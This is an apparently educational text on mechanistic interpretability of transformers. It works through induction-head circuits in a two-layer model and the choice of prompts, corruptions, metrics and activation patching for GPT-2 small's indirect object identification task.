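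The two papers didn't settle whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, partly because Jain and Wallace had a different standard for explanation than Wiegreffe and Pinter. Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to identify the inputs responsible for a prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a plausible explanation can be useful even if it isn't the only one. For the classroom circuits, the patching exercises test whether the answer depends on a particular head.

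How much attention patterns reveal about a head's function also depends on its layer. Luger and colleagues could identify the line-width head's three behaviours largely from its patterns. But the patterns of a middle-layer head that helps pick answers to multiple-choice questions gave them "only a vague sense" of its function, and they had to analyse its features before they could form a hypothesis.

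## Taking apart the induction circuit in a two-layer model

A stripe in an attention plot shows where an induction head attends, but not how the head finds those positions or what it copies from them. In ARENA's exercises, students work out both from the weights of a model with two attention layers and no MLPs.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the score that a head gives a source depends only on the tokens and positions of the source and the destination. Compare two sequences and the answers that induction should give:

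```
A B C D A   →  B
C B A D A   →  D
```

B, D and the final A have the same positions in both sequences, so a head at the final A gives B the same score in both, and D the same score in both. It therefore can't score B higher than D in one sequence and D higher than B in the other. Adding more heads to the layer doesn't help, because they all read the same input and none can use another's output.

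One-layer models still copy a lot. In the one that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to, and they attended to tokens that often follow the current one in text generally. These models came closest to induction with words that split into pieces. At the fragment "R", a head would attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph", which works because the single token " Ralph" contains both the fragment and its continuation.

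A one-layer model can also learn to continue repeated blocks that all have the same length, since a head can attend a fixed distance back. A student who uses a one-layer model as a control should vary the block length.

### A B C A by hand

In the problem set from Transformer Circuits Thread, learners write out each weight of an induction circuit. The blog Fruit of Preterition recommends a similar exercise, designing an induction head from two attention layers, though its author says they may be overestimating how much it taught them.

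A small version needs a residual stream of nine numbers, in three blocks of three. One block holds the current token, one holds the token before it, and one holds the prediction, which the unembedding reads. A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). The start-of-text token, BOS, is all zeros. In layer 0, the previous-token head attends one place back and copies the token block it finds there into the "follows" block:

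| Position | Token | Token block | "Follows" block after layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BOS | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 1 | A | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 3 | C | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 4 | A | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |

The induction head in layer 1 computes its query from the token block and its keys from the "follows" block. At position 4 the query is (1, 0, 0), which matches only the key at position 2, where B follows A. The head's OV circuit then copies B's token block into the prediction block, which raises B's score.

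The attention on B depends on how high a match scores. If a match scores 1 and the other four positions score 0, softmax puts only 0.40 of the attention on B. If the weights scale the match score up to 10, B gets 0.9998.

Position 3 has no match because no earlier token follows a C. All four scores are 0, so the head spreads its attention evenly and copies a mixture of A, B and C. Adding 5 to the score of BOS for every query fixes this. At position 3, BOS then gets 0.98 of the weight and contributes nothing because its value is zero. At position 4, B still gets 0.993. Trained induction heads also attend to the first token when they find no match.

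Leaving out BOS breaks the example. The first A could attend only to itself, so the previous-token head would mark it as following A. The final A would then match both the first A and B, and A and B would tie as predictions.

### The four terms in the attention score

After layer 0, the stream at position i is the token's embedding e_i plus r_i, the previous-token head's output. Writing W for the induction head's QK matrix, the score is:

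```
score(i, j) = (e_i + r_i)ᵀ W (e_j + r_j)

            = e_iᵀ W e_j     neither side uses the earlier head
            + e_iᵀ W r_j     K-composition
            + r_iᵀ W e_j     Q-composition
            + r_iᵀ W r_j     both
```

In K-composition, the later head makes its keys from an earlier head's output, and in Q-composition it makes its queries from that output. Suppose W rewarded identical tokens in only one of the four terms. At the final A, the head would do the following:

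| Active term | What has to match | Position read | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Current token and source token | 1 and 4 | A |
| K-composition | Current token and the source's predecessor | 2 | B |
| Q-composition | The current token's predecessor and source token | 3 | C |
| Both | The two predecessors | 4 | A |

Only the K-composition term gives induction here, but a real two-layer model has many more terms. In ARENA's model, the query and key inputs to a layer-1 head are each the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and the outputs of twelve layer-0 heads, so the full expansion of the attention score has 14 × 14 = 196 terms.

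V-composition changes what the head copies without changing its attention pattern. If the induction head still attends to B at position 2 but takes its value from the "follows" block instead of the token block, it copies A, and the model predicts A.

Elhage and colleagues describe two heads joined by V-composition as a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers can move information from two places back. On A B C A this gives the final A a copy of B, which happens to be the right answer, but on A B C D A it gives C, when the right answer is still B. In the problem set's version, the heads use only an eighth of their combined capacity for this and the rest for ordinary copying from the previous token.

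### Induction through Q-composition

Q-composition can also produce induction if the heads pass positions rather than tokens. In A B C A, a layer-0 head at the final A attends to the earlier A and copies its position, 1. The layer-1 head adds one and attends to position 2. Its attention pattern is the same as before, but the layer-0 head's output now reaches it through the query.

The problem set calls this pointer arithmetic and carries it out with rotations. If position n is a point on a circle at an angle of 30n degrees, adding one means turning 30 degrees. The head turns the copied position from 30 to 60 degrees, where its dot product with position 2 is 1. Its dot products with positions 1 and 3 are 0.87, so the head has to scale up the difference or combine several frequencies to pick out a single position.

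An attention plot can't distinguish this algorithm from the K-composition version. The design of ARENA's model rules out the direct form of this algorithm. According to arena-in-12-weeks, the model adds position embeddings only to the inputs of its queries and keys, so a head can't copy them through its values. GPT-2 small adds position embeddings to the residual stream, so it could use either algorithm.

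### Ablating heads in the ARENA model

The checkpoint has the same width as GPT-2 small but no layer norm. According to arena-in-12-weeks, keeping positions out of the values made induction heads form two to three times earlier in training. The checkpoint uses the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer, so token IDs saved from a GPT-2 notebook will stand for different words.

In this checkpoint, 0.7 is the main previous-token head, and 1.4 and 1.10 are the induction heads. These numbers don't carry over to other models. For instance, TransformerLens's own two-layer attention-only model has its previous-token head at 0.3, according to the blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*. Layers are also easy to mix up. *Interpretability*, a set of student notes by cohlem (2025), first lists the layer-1 induction heads as 4 and 7, then as 4 and 10. The 7 probably came from 0.7.

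The companion course arena-in-12-weeks recommends measuring the loss on the second copy of a repeated block under three conditions: with the model untouched, with a candidate head ablated, and with a low-scoring head ablated. Ablating the candidate should increase the loss more than ablating the low-scoring head. The usual first attempt sets the head's output to zero, but cohlem's notes recommend replacing it with an average, as Wang and colleagues did.

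Two induction heads can do much the same job, so removing only 1.4 may understate their importance. Students should also ablate 1.4 and 1.10 together. Removing 0.7 should raise the loss too, but students can't tell from the higher loss alone which later head depended on it. To test 1.4, they can plot its attention pattern again with 0.7 ablated and check whether the stripe fades. If ablating 1.10 changes the pattern of 1.4, the code has a bug, because heads in the same layer can't affect each other's patterns.

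### Testing the weights for copying and matching

Ablation shows that a head matters on particular inputs. The weights allow a test across the whole vocabulary, with no prompt. If 1.4 copies, then attending to a token should raise that token's own logit more than any other. If it matches through 0.7, then a query made from token X should score highest against the key for "follows X". The code below tests both on 1,000 random tokens:

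```
OV_prev = model.W_V[0, 7] @ model.W_O[0, 7]
OV_ind  = model.W_V[1, 4] @ model.W_O[1, 4]
QK_ind  = model.W_Q[1, 4] @ model.W_K[1, 4].T

ids = torch.randint(0, model.cfg.d_vocab, (1000,),
                    device=model.W_E.device)
E = model.W_E[ids]

copies  = (E @ OV_ind @ model.W_U).argmax(-1) == ids
matches = (E @ QK_ind @ (model.W_E @ OV_prev).T).argmax(-1) == ids
print(copies.float().mean(), matches.float().mean())
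```

A sample is enough because the full OV matrix has a row and a column for each of 50,278 tokens, or about 2.5 billion entries, and would fill 10 gigabytes. Random guessing would pick the right token about once in 50,000 tries. Counting a token as copied if it ranks in the top five is also reasonable, because the top-ranked token is sometimes the same word with different capitalization or spacing.

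Since 1.4 and 1.10 often read the same source, their outputs add up, and students can run the copying test on the sum of their OV matrices. A script by Mihonarium plots part of this sum as a heatmap. It also trains a new matrix of the same rank as one head, 64, to copy as many tokens as possible, and runs the copying test on that matrix. This gives students an idea of how much a single head could copy. A rank of 64 doesn't rule out good copying, because among vectors of equal length, each has a larger dot product with itself than with any other, even if there are far more vectors than dimensions.

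Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues instead. An eigenvector of the full OV matrix with a positive eigenvalue is a combination of tokens that raises its own logits, so a copying head should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads in their two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the OV matrix and the QK matrix taken through the previous-token head. The positive signs were new evidence even though they had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, because strong K-composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

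The eigenvalue test can mislead, as they acknowledged. This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the −1 on its diagonal means that the first token lowers its own logit:

```
-1   3
-2   4
```

The matching test has to take `argmax` over the sources for a fixed query, because scores for different queries aren't comparable. Adding the same amount to all of one query's scores doesn't change its attention pattern. As a control, a student can replace `OV_prev` with the OV matrix of another layer-0 head. The matches should mostly disappear if head 0.7 supplies them.

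### Composition scores

A student who doesn't yet know which heads work together can compute a composition score for every pair. Elhage and colleagues multiply the earlier head's OV matrix by the matrix through which the later head would read it. They then divide the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices:

```
Q-composition:  ‖W_QK²ᵀ W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)
K-composition:  ‖W_QK²  W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)
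V-composition:  ‖W_OV²  W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_OV²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)
```

The superscripts 1 and 2 stand for the earlier and later head. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The hand-built circuit scores 0.58 for K-composition and 0 for the other two, because only the induction head's keys read the "follows" block.

With 12 heads in each layer, there are 144 pairs and 432 scores. To interpret them, a student needs a baseline, which is the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. For a stream of 768 numbers, this is about 1/√768, or 0.036. Strong composition also gives fairly low scores. If the later head reads exactly the 64 directions that the earlier head writes, and all have equal strength, the score is 1/√64, or 0.125. It is higher only when a few directions dominate. In the composition circuit, the K-composition scores for head 0.7 with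 heads 1.4 and 1.10 should be well above the baseline.

In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found significant K-composition with only one layer-0 head, and most pairs of heads scored below the random baseline. A bug in their linear algebra library affected the published diagram, so students should compare their plots with the corrected version further down the page.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tests V-composition separately, in case many weak pairs of heads have an important combined effect. The test saves the attention patterns from a normal run and keeps them fixed in every later run. The next run records each head's output but passes on zeros, which leaves only the direct path from embedding to logits. Another run replaces the zeros with the recorded outputs, so each head contributes once but can't read new output from an earlier head. Repeating this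 step brings in longer chains of heads, and the change in loss at each step shows how much they add. Chains of two heads added little. The test doesn't measure Q- or K-composition, because the fixed patterns already include their effects.

A composition score measures whether a later head can read an earlier head's output, not whether it does so on a given prompt. It also mixes the strength of the directions with how well they line up. *Formalizing composition*, a forum post, separates the two and treats the Frobenius score as only one candidate measure. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compare only the subspaces that the heads read from and write to, using the angles between them. On the indirect object identification task, their measure picked out the known links between heads more clearly than the composition score did.

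### Mixing up Q, K and V

The letter in each name refers to the later head's input. The induction circuit is K-composition because head 1.4 uses the information from head 0.7 in its keys. A student might mistake it for V-composition because 0.7 sends that information through its own values.

The explainer *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp* mixes up the two sides of the match. It correctly describes the induction head as finding a position whose predecessor was A, but elsewhere it describes a search for the "same predecessor", the rule in the last row of the table of terms above. On A B C A, that rule makes the final A attend to itself. The explainer also attributes the "keep … in bay" error to heads in the same layer being unable to use one another's outputs, but the error happens inside a single head.

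The circuit works because the previous-token head writes into different directions from the token embeddings, although the notes by cohlem describe it as writing into "the embedding subspace". If the directions were the same, the induction head couldn't distinguish "is A" from "follows A". In the hand example, the token block at the final A would hold both A and C. That position would match itself best, so the head would copy mainly A and C instead of B.

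A coding mistake can also swap the labels for Q-composition and K-composition. Elhage and colleagues multiply matrices by column vectors, while TransformerLens uses row vectors, so the products run in the opposite order and the transpose moves from the Q-composition product to the K-composition product. In TransformerLens the K-composition product is `OV_prev @ QK_ind.T`, and without the `.T` it measures Q-composition. A student who reverses the order but leaves the transpose where the paper has it will report strong Q-composition in a circuit that uses K-composition.

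### From the teaching model to GPT-2 small

Even in a two-layer model, the mechanism is less tidy than in the hand example, where every token has its own dimension. A real head has 64 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens, so the previous-token head has to compress what it writes and the induction head has to match compressed copies. The forum post *How do induction heads actually work in transformers with finite capacity* proposes two detailed accounts of how this could work. Quick tests on a two-layer model suggested that the ideal mechanism was incomplete and that neither account explained the behaviour well. In causal scrubbing, a more systematic test, the simple picture recovers only part of the model's performance.

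Some of the missing behaviour may involve matching more than one token. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, another blog post, describes a head in a two-layer model that stores a rough average of the last four or five tokens. An induction head can combine this with the usual previous-token information to continue repeated sequences of two to five tokens.

GPT-2 small has ten more layers than the two-layer model, plus MLPs that can transform a token before an attention head reads it. Researchers usually identify its induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, which doesn't establish that they use the two-layer mechanism. *Some common confusion about induction heads* notes that Anthropic's papers define the heads both by mechanism and by behaviour. Its author had met many people who wrongly believed that researchers had already worked out the mechanism in larger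 models. The post also reports heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on context but have low induction scores, and whose function was unclear.

Larger models also copy meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes token induction heads, which copy text token by token, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words or ideas. Ablating the token induction heads in Llama-2-7b, a model with about 7 billion parameters, made it paraphrase text that it would otherwise have copied exactly. A test on random tokens would miss concept induction, because random tokens have no meaning to paraphrase.

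### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They argued that induction heads are its main source, partly because it improved sharply when these heads formed during training.

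Many people use the same term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains a few solved examples and the model has to solve another. The two abilities may depend on different heads. A model can get better at predicting a long article by recognising repeated names and phrases. But to give the opposite of "hot" after three other pairs of opposites, it has to work out the task, and the answer may not be in the prompt for an induction head to copy.

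Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task the few-shot examples share. They ablated both kinds in 12 language models and found that few-shot performance depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. This is good evidence against treating induction heads as the main mechanism of few-shot learning. It does not refute Olsson and colleagues' result on small attention-only models, for which they had causal evidence and used a different measure.

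Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training. Many function vector heads started as induction heads and changed later, which led the researchers to suggest that induction helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. If so, in-context learning could improve when induction heads form, even though other heads contribute most to few-shot performance in the finished model.

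## Choosing prompts and a metric for indirect object identification

Students need only a repeated block of random tokens for the induction exercises, but for the Mary and John task they have to write prompts, decide what to compare them with, and choose a metric. These choices affect which heads they find in later experiments.

### Building the prompts

Patching copies an internal value from one prompt into the same position in another, so names must be single tokens and all prompts from one template must have the same length. In TransformerLens, you can check a name with `model.to_single_token(" Mary")`, which raises an error if the name splits into several tokens. Padding shorter prompts on the left aligns END across prompts, but S2 can still be at different positions.

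Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and 100 English first names, and drew places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. In most templates one person gives something to the other, but in two of them one person "said to" the other. Each template came in two name orders. If A is the indirect object and B is the subject, the Mary and John sentence is ABBA, because the names appear as Mary, John, John and then the answer, Mary. If it opened with "John and Mary", it would be BABA. A student who uses only ABBA prompts can't distinguish a model that finds the unrepeated name from one that always picks the first name.

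The TransformerLens notebook uses four pairs of names and repeats each name in turn, which gives eight prompts and covers both orders. These are its logit differences, sorted by order:

| Opening names | ABBA | BABA |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3.20 | 3.34 |
| Tom and James | 2.71 | 3.80 |
| Dan and Sid | 1.72 | 5.28 |
| Martin and Amy | 2.60 | 5.77 |
| Average | 2.56 | 4.55 |

The overall average is 3.55, but someone who wrote only ABBA prompts would have reported 2.56. Repeating each name in turn also cancels any general preference for one name, such as the bias in the final layer norm that adds 1 to the logit of " John" relative to " Mary". The table doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of the names, because Sid is always the answer in the BABA version and Dan in the ABBA version. To separate them, a student needs four prompts per pair, with both opening orders and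 each name repeated in turn.

### What each corruption changes

A corrupted prompt should remove the information under study and leave everything else alone. The names in the original sentence are Mary, John, John.

| Corruption | Names | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip S2 | Mary, John, Mary | Which name repeats, where its first copy is, the answer | Both names, and the fact that one repeats |
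| New name at S2 only | Mary, John, Alice | No name repeats, so there is no single answer | Mary and John in their places |
| Three new names (ABC) | Alice, Bob, Carol | No name repeats, and Mary and John are gone | The wording, and the fact that names fill these places |
| Reverse the opening | John, Mary, John | Where the first copy of the repeated name is | Both names, which one repeats, the answer |
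| Swap the names throughout | John, Mary, Mary | Which name repeats, the answer | Where the first copy is |
| New names, same pattern | Alice, Bob, Bob | Both names, and so the answer | Where the first copy is, and the fact that one repeats |
| Gaussian noise at S2 | Mary, John, noise | The vector at S2 no longer matches any word | All the other tokens |

Wang and colleagues replaced all three names to make the ABC set, though some descriptions show only the third name as new. Changing S2 alone also removes the repetition, but it leaves " Mary" and " John" in the prompt for later heads to copy.

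Courses usually flip S2. A name should come next in both prompts, so comparing them doesn't reveal how the model works that out, or how it handles anything else the prompts share. For instance, if a head at S2 writes only "this name is a repeat", without indicating which name or where, its output is the same in both runs and patching it has no effect.

Wang and colleagues show how much the choice of altered prompt matters. They took the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which carry the repeat signal to END, from several altered prompts and inserted them into runs on the originals. The original logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 2.45 when the altered prompts had new names in the same pattern, 1.77 when the names were swapped throughout, −0.99 when the opening was reversed, and −3.16 when S2 was flipped. A student who tried only new names might conclude that these heads matter little. Reversing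 the opening gives the most surprising result, because "Mary" is the right answer to both prompts, yet the patched model prefers "John". The heads evidently pass on where the first "John" was as well as the name itself.

### An average that still contained the clue

In an early version of their work, the IOI researchers ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over IOI prompts from the same template. They mistakenly expected this to remove the information needed for the task. When they ablated the duplicate-token and induction heads, which detect the repeated name, the model did almost as well as before.

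Averaging a head's output over IOI prompts was a problem because a name repeats in every one of them. Suppose a duplicate-token head writes two numbers at S2. The first is 1 if the name is a repeat and 0 if it isn't, and the second is +1 for John and −1 for Mary. The head writes (1, +1) when John repeats and (1, −1) when Mary repeats, and the average is (1, 0). Replacing the head's output with this average removes the name but keeps the fact that there was a repeat, which later heads could still use.

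They fixed this by averaging over the ABC set, where no name repeats, so the first number in the example averages 0. They took a separate average for each template, because position 10 may hold a name in one template and a verb in another, and averaging across templates would destroy grammatical information as well. A student can avoid the mistake by listing what all the prompts in the averaging set have in common, because the average keeps all of it. For example, if the prompts all have the same name order, the average can also reveal where the first copy was.

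### Logit difference, probability and accuracy

The code below computes the logit difference, logit(" Mary") − logit(" John") at END, for the original sentence and its S2-flipped twin:

```
mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")
john = model.to_single_token(" John")

def logit_diff(prompt):
    end = model(prompt)[0, -1]
    return (end[mary] - end[john]).item()

start = "When Mary and John went to the store,"
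clean     = logit_diff(start + " John gave a drink to")
corrupted = logit_diff(start + " Mary gave a drink to")
```

Both calls subtract " John" from " Mary". The right answer to the second prompt is "John", so the corrupted value should be negative.

The probability of " Mary" also depends on the logits of every other token. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head helps the model produce a name but doesn't help it choose between the two names. In the notebook example from the first section, adding 1 to both names' logits would raise the probability of " Mary" from 70% to 83% and leave the logit difference at 2.74.

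Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right name has the highest logit of all 50,257 tokens. It is easy to understand, but it changes only when the top token changes. A patch that moves the logit difference from −3.5 to −0.5 removes most of the model's preference for the wrong name, but the prompt still counts as wrong.

KL divergence is another option. It measures how far the whole output distribution is from the one in the clean run. Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable for finding circuits. Unlike the logit difference, it also responds to changes unrelated to the two names.

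### The recovery formula

Students usually rescale the logit difference, m, so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean value:

```
recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)
```

In the TransformerLens notebook, the clean average is 3.55 and the corrupted average is −3.55. If a patch brings the average to 0.71, the recovery is (0.71 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 0.60. A recovery below 0 means the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong name, and a recovery above 1 means it raised the average above that of the clean run.

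The same recovery can correspond to different behaviour depending on how the prompts are corrupted. With S2 flipped, a recovery of 0.60 means the model gives " Mary" about twice the probability of " John". With ABC prompts, the average logit difference on the corrupted prompts should be near 0 because neither name appears. A recovery of 0.60 then means a logit difference of about 2.1, which makes " Mary" roughly eight times as likely as " John".

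*Finding circuits in language models* warns that the formula breaks down when the clean and corrupted values are close. If they are 1.00 and 0.90, a patched value of 1.05 gives a recovery of 1.5, and 0.85 gives −0.5, although the two patched values differ by only 0.2. Reversing the opening names can bring the clean and corrupted values close together, since the answer stays the same. A student can also cause this by updating the "correct" name for the corrupted prompts. In the notebook, the corrupted set contains the same eight prompts in a different order, so with the names updated, both averages would be 3.55 and the code would divide by zero.

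The notebook averages the logit differences first and then divides, which is safer. If a student calculates a recovery for each prompt and averages those, one pair with a tiny gap can dominate the result.

Zhang and Nanda found an example of this in arithmetic prompts. An earlier metric divided the change in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. Replacing the numbers in the prompt usually made the latter probability tiny, so the metric greatly exaggerated the differences between layers.

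### How the choices change the heads found

Zhang and Nanda tested these choices on 500 IOI prompts. They corrupted each prompt, restored the clean output of one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average effect. In the first two rows, "replaced" means they put the other name at S2, and in the last two it means they put random names at IO and S1.

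| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 replaced | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S2 replaced | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise at S2 | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise at S2 | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| IO and S1 replaced | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
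| IO and S1 replaced | Probability | 9.9 | None |

The position of the corruption made the biggest difference. Changing S2 revealed heads that carry the repeat signal but missed two of the three published name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. Changing the two opening names revealed all three name movers, at least when measured by logit difference, but none of the S-inhibition heads. If a student runs only the usual S2 flip and doesn't find 9.6, their code may still be correct.

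Using probability as the metric can miss harmful heads because probability can't fall below zero. With S2 replaced, " Mary" would have an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the 0.027 cut-off. With ABC prompts, the probability was 0.0005, and neither harmful head reached the cut-off.

Noise made head 0.10 appear harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. It also disturbed the name movers, which normally put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. With noise, they put 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on S1. When Zhang and Nanda restored the values of the S-inhibition heads, the logit difference recovered fully after a name replacement (1.04) but only about halfway after noise (0.49). They suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike anything it saw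 in training, though they call this evidence tentative.

They recommend replacing tokens where possible, measuring logit difference and trying several positions. Noise remains an option when no suitable replacement has the same number of tokens. Part of their case is that the results agree with the published circuit, but Wang and colleagues found that circuit using replaced names and logit difference, so the comparison somewhat favours those methods. The change in the name movers' attention is better evidence against noise because it doesn't depend on the choice of metric.

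### Why one paper reports 79.7% and another 99.3%

Students will find conflicting figures for GPT-2 small's accuracy on this task. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report 79.7% (239 of 300 prompts) and describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported. But Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, and their figure measures only how often the model scored the correct name above the repeated one.

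Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead had the model generate three tokens and required the first one containing a letter or digit to match the correct name exactly. If the model continues "John gave a drink to" with "the", it fails their test, even if it gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John". A conference reviewer had criticised an earlier draft of the IOI paper for not making clear that the task was only to rank one name above the other.

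Most of the failures involved one object. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255, or 7.5%. In five runs with different random prompts, overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and the failure rate on prompts with "the keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%. The most likely explanation is that "the keys to" often comes before "the", as in "the keys to the car". A student can test this by printing the top token and the logit difference for the same prompts. If the top token is " the" and the logit difference is still positive, the model hasn't confused the names.

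Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for internal signs of failure using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Among 24,576 features at layer 8, the one most strongly linked to failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". Removing it didn't improve accuracy on the keys prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. A simple classifier also predicted failures about as well from the raw residual stream as from the top 100 features, and the cryptographic feature ranked first in only one of the five runs. They concluded that the effect of the word is real but that the feature doesn't explain it. The scoring rule adds further doubt, since many of the "failures" may have nothing to do with identifying the indirect object.

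### Variation behind the average

An average logit difference can also hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose the model scores 2 and 5 on two prompts and a proposed circuit scores 5 and 2. Both average 3.5, so the circuit seems to match the model perfectly, even though it is off by 3 on each prompt. One reviewer of the IOI paper raised this problem, and the published circuit looks much worse if one averages the absolute error on each prompt.

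Variengien, a co-author of the IOI paper, says the standard deviation of the model's own logit difference is around 30% of the mean. He suspects that different names trigger different internal structure. The team gave a figure of about 40% when they announced the paper. For the eight notebook prompts, the standard deviation is more than a third of the mean.

The average is still a sensible measure for studying why the model usually prefers the right name. It is a poor one for studying mistakes, because a few unusual prompts may account for most of them. Students should keep the value for each prompt, along with its names, order, template and object, so they can easily spot a group like the keys prompts.

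## Running activation patching and reading the results

Activation patching is the main experiment in the Mary and John exercises. Students usually run direct logit attribution first, because it needs only one ordinary run of the model and shows which components contribute directly to the answer.

### Direct logit attribution

Every token has a direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. Subtracting the direction for " John" from the one for " Mary" gives a direction that raises the logit difference. A component's share is the dot product of this direction with whatever the component wrote at END:

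```
share(c) = (output of c at END / s) · (u_Mary − u_John)
```

Here s is the scaling factor of the final layer norm, taken from the real run and held fixed. The shares add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant that comes from the biases. In the TransformerLens notebook, this calculation gives an average of 3.552 over the eight prompts, exactly the measured value. The constant cancels there because each name is the right answer as often as the wrong one. For the Mary and John sentence alone, the final bias is 1 higher for " John" than for " Mary", so the shares should add up to about 1 more than the measured logit difference.

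Adding up the shares layer by layer gives the score the model would have if all later layers were deleted. This technique is called the logit lens. The score stays near zero until layer 7, as *Finding circuits in language models* describes. Attention layer 9 adds almost all of it, and layers 10 and 11 then lower it. Heads 9.9 and 9.6 account for most of the increase, with 9.9 alone contributing 2.99. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 cause most of the decrease.

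This plot only measures what each head writes along one direction, so tiny shares before layer 9 don't mean that the earlier heads are irrelevant. Heads 7.9 and 8.6 write to END a signal that "John" is the repeated name, and where head 9.9 attends depends on that signal. The signal doesn't have to point towards " Mary" or " John" in the unembedding, so heads 7.9 and 8.6 can have tiny shares even if 9.9 would attend to the wrong name without them. To find them, a student has to change their outputs and see how the answer changes.

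### Three forward passes

The clean prompt is the Mary and John sentence, and the corrupted prompt has "Mary" at S2.

```
clean_logits, clean_cache = run(clean_tokens), saving all activations
corrupted_logits          = run(corrupted_tokens)

for each site:                        # e.g. layer 5, position 10
    patched_logits = run(corrupted_tokens), but with the value
                     at this site replaced by clean_cache[site]
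    result[site]   = recovery(patched_logits)
```

The clean and corrupted passes each run once, and the patched pass runs once for each site. The model recomputes everything after the patched site, so the patch can affect the output through any later component. Recovery is the rescaled logit difference from the previous section, where 0 means the patch left the corrupted score unchanged and 1 means it restored the clean score.

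### From coarse to fine

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching large pieces of the model first and then smaller ones. The notebook follows this order. Each of its prompts has 15 tokens, the same length as the Mary and John sentence.

| What to patch | Patched runs | Where the effect is |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, by layer and position | 180 | S2 in early layers, then END |
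| Attention outputs, by layer and position | 180 | S2 in early layers, END in later ones |
| MLP outputs, by layer and position | 180 | Little effect, except for MLP 0 at S2 |
| One head's output, at all positions | 144 | 3.0, 5.5, 6.9; 7.9, 8.6, 8.10; 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 |
| One head's values | 144 | The heads in layers 7 and 8 |
| One head's attention pattern | 144 | The earlier and later heads |

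The effect of MLP 0 is probably misleading. Nanda guesses that in GPT-2 small this layer works as an extension of the embedding, and that later layers get the token's identity from its output. The two prompts differ only in the token at S2, so patching MLP 0 there is almost the same as changing that token.

The head sweep shows which heads matter but not which token positions they write to. A tutorial by Heimersheim (posting as StefanHex) adds a loop over positions and plots one row per head and one column per token. For GPT-2 small this takes 2,160 patched runs. In much larger models, researchers can use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. According to Nanda's post *How to Think About Activation Patching*, it works best for small changes and poorly when the patch replaces a whole residual stream.

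The last two rows of the table follow from the choice of prompts. The clean and corrupted prompts are identical before S2, and no position can attend to a later one, so the activations at positions 0 to 9 are the same in both runs. Head 9.9 attends from END to " Mary" in the clean run and mainly to " John" in the corrupted one. The values at those two positions are the same in both runs, so only the attention pattern matters. At S2, head 3.0 attends to the earlier copy of the current name, which is at position 4 for "John" and position 2 for "Mary", so its pattern matters too. Head 7.9 attends from END to S2 in both runs, but the information there differs, so its values matter.

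Students can also patch a head's queries or keys separately. Flipping S2 leaves 9.9's keys at " Mary" and the first " John" unchanged, so restoring the clean queries should account for most of the head's patching effect. Nanda describes this head's pattern as a logical AND between a query that carries "John is repeated" and keys that carry which name is where. To study the keys, a student has to corrupt the opening names instead.

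Two details in the teaching material can make a correct sweep look wrong. The notebook's text at one point calls head 5.0 an induction head, but its code plots head number 65, which is head 5.5 (5 × 12 + 5 = 65). *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, an earlier version of the course page from arena-in-12-weeks, told students to expect heads 9.6 and 10.0 to stand out along with 9.9, but they don't with the usual S2 flip.

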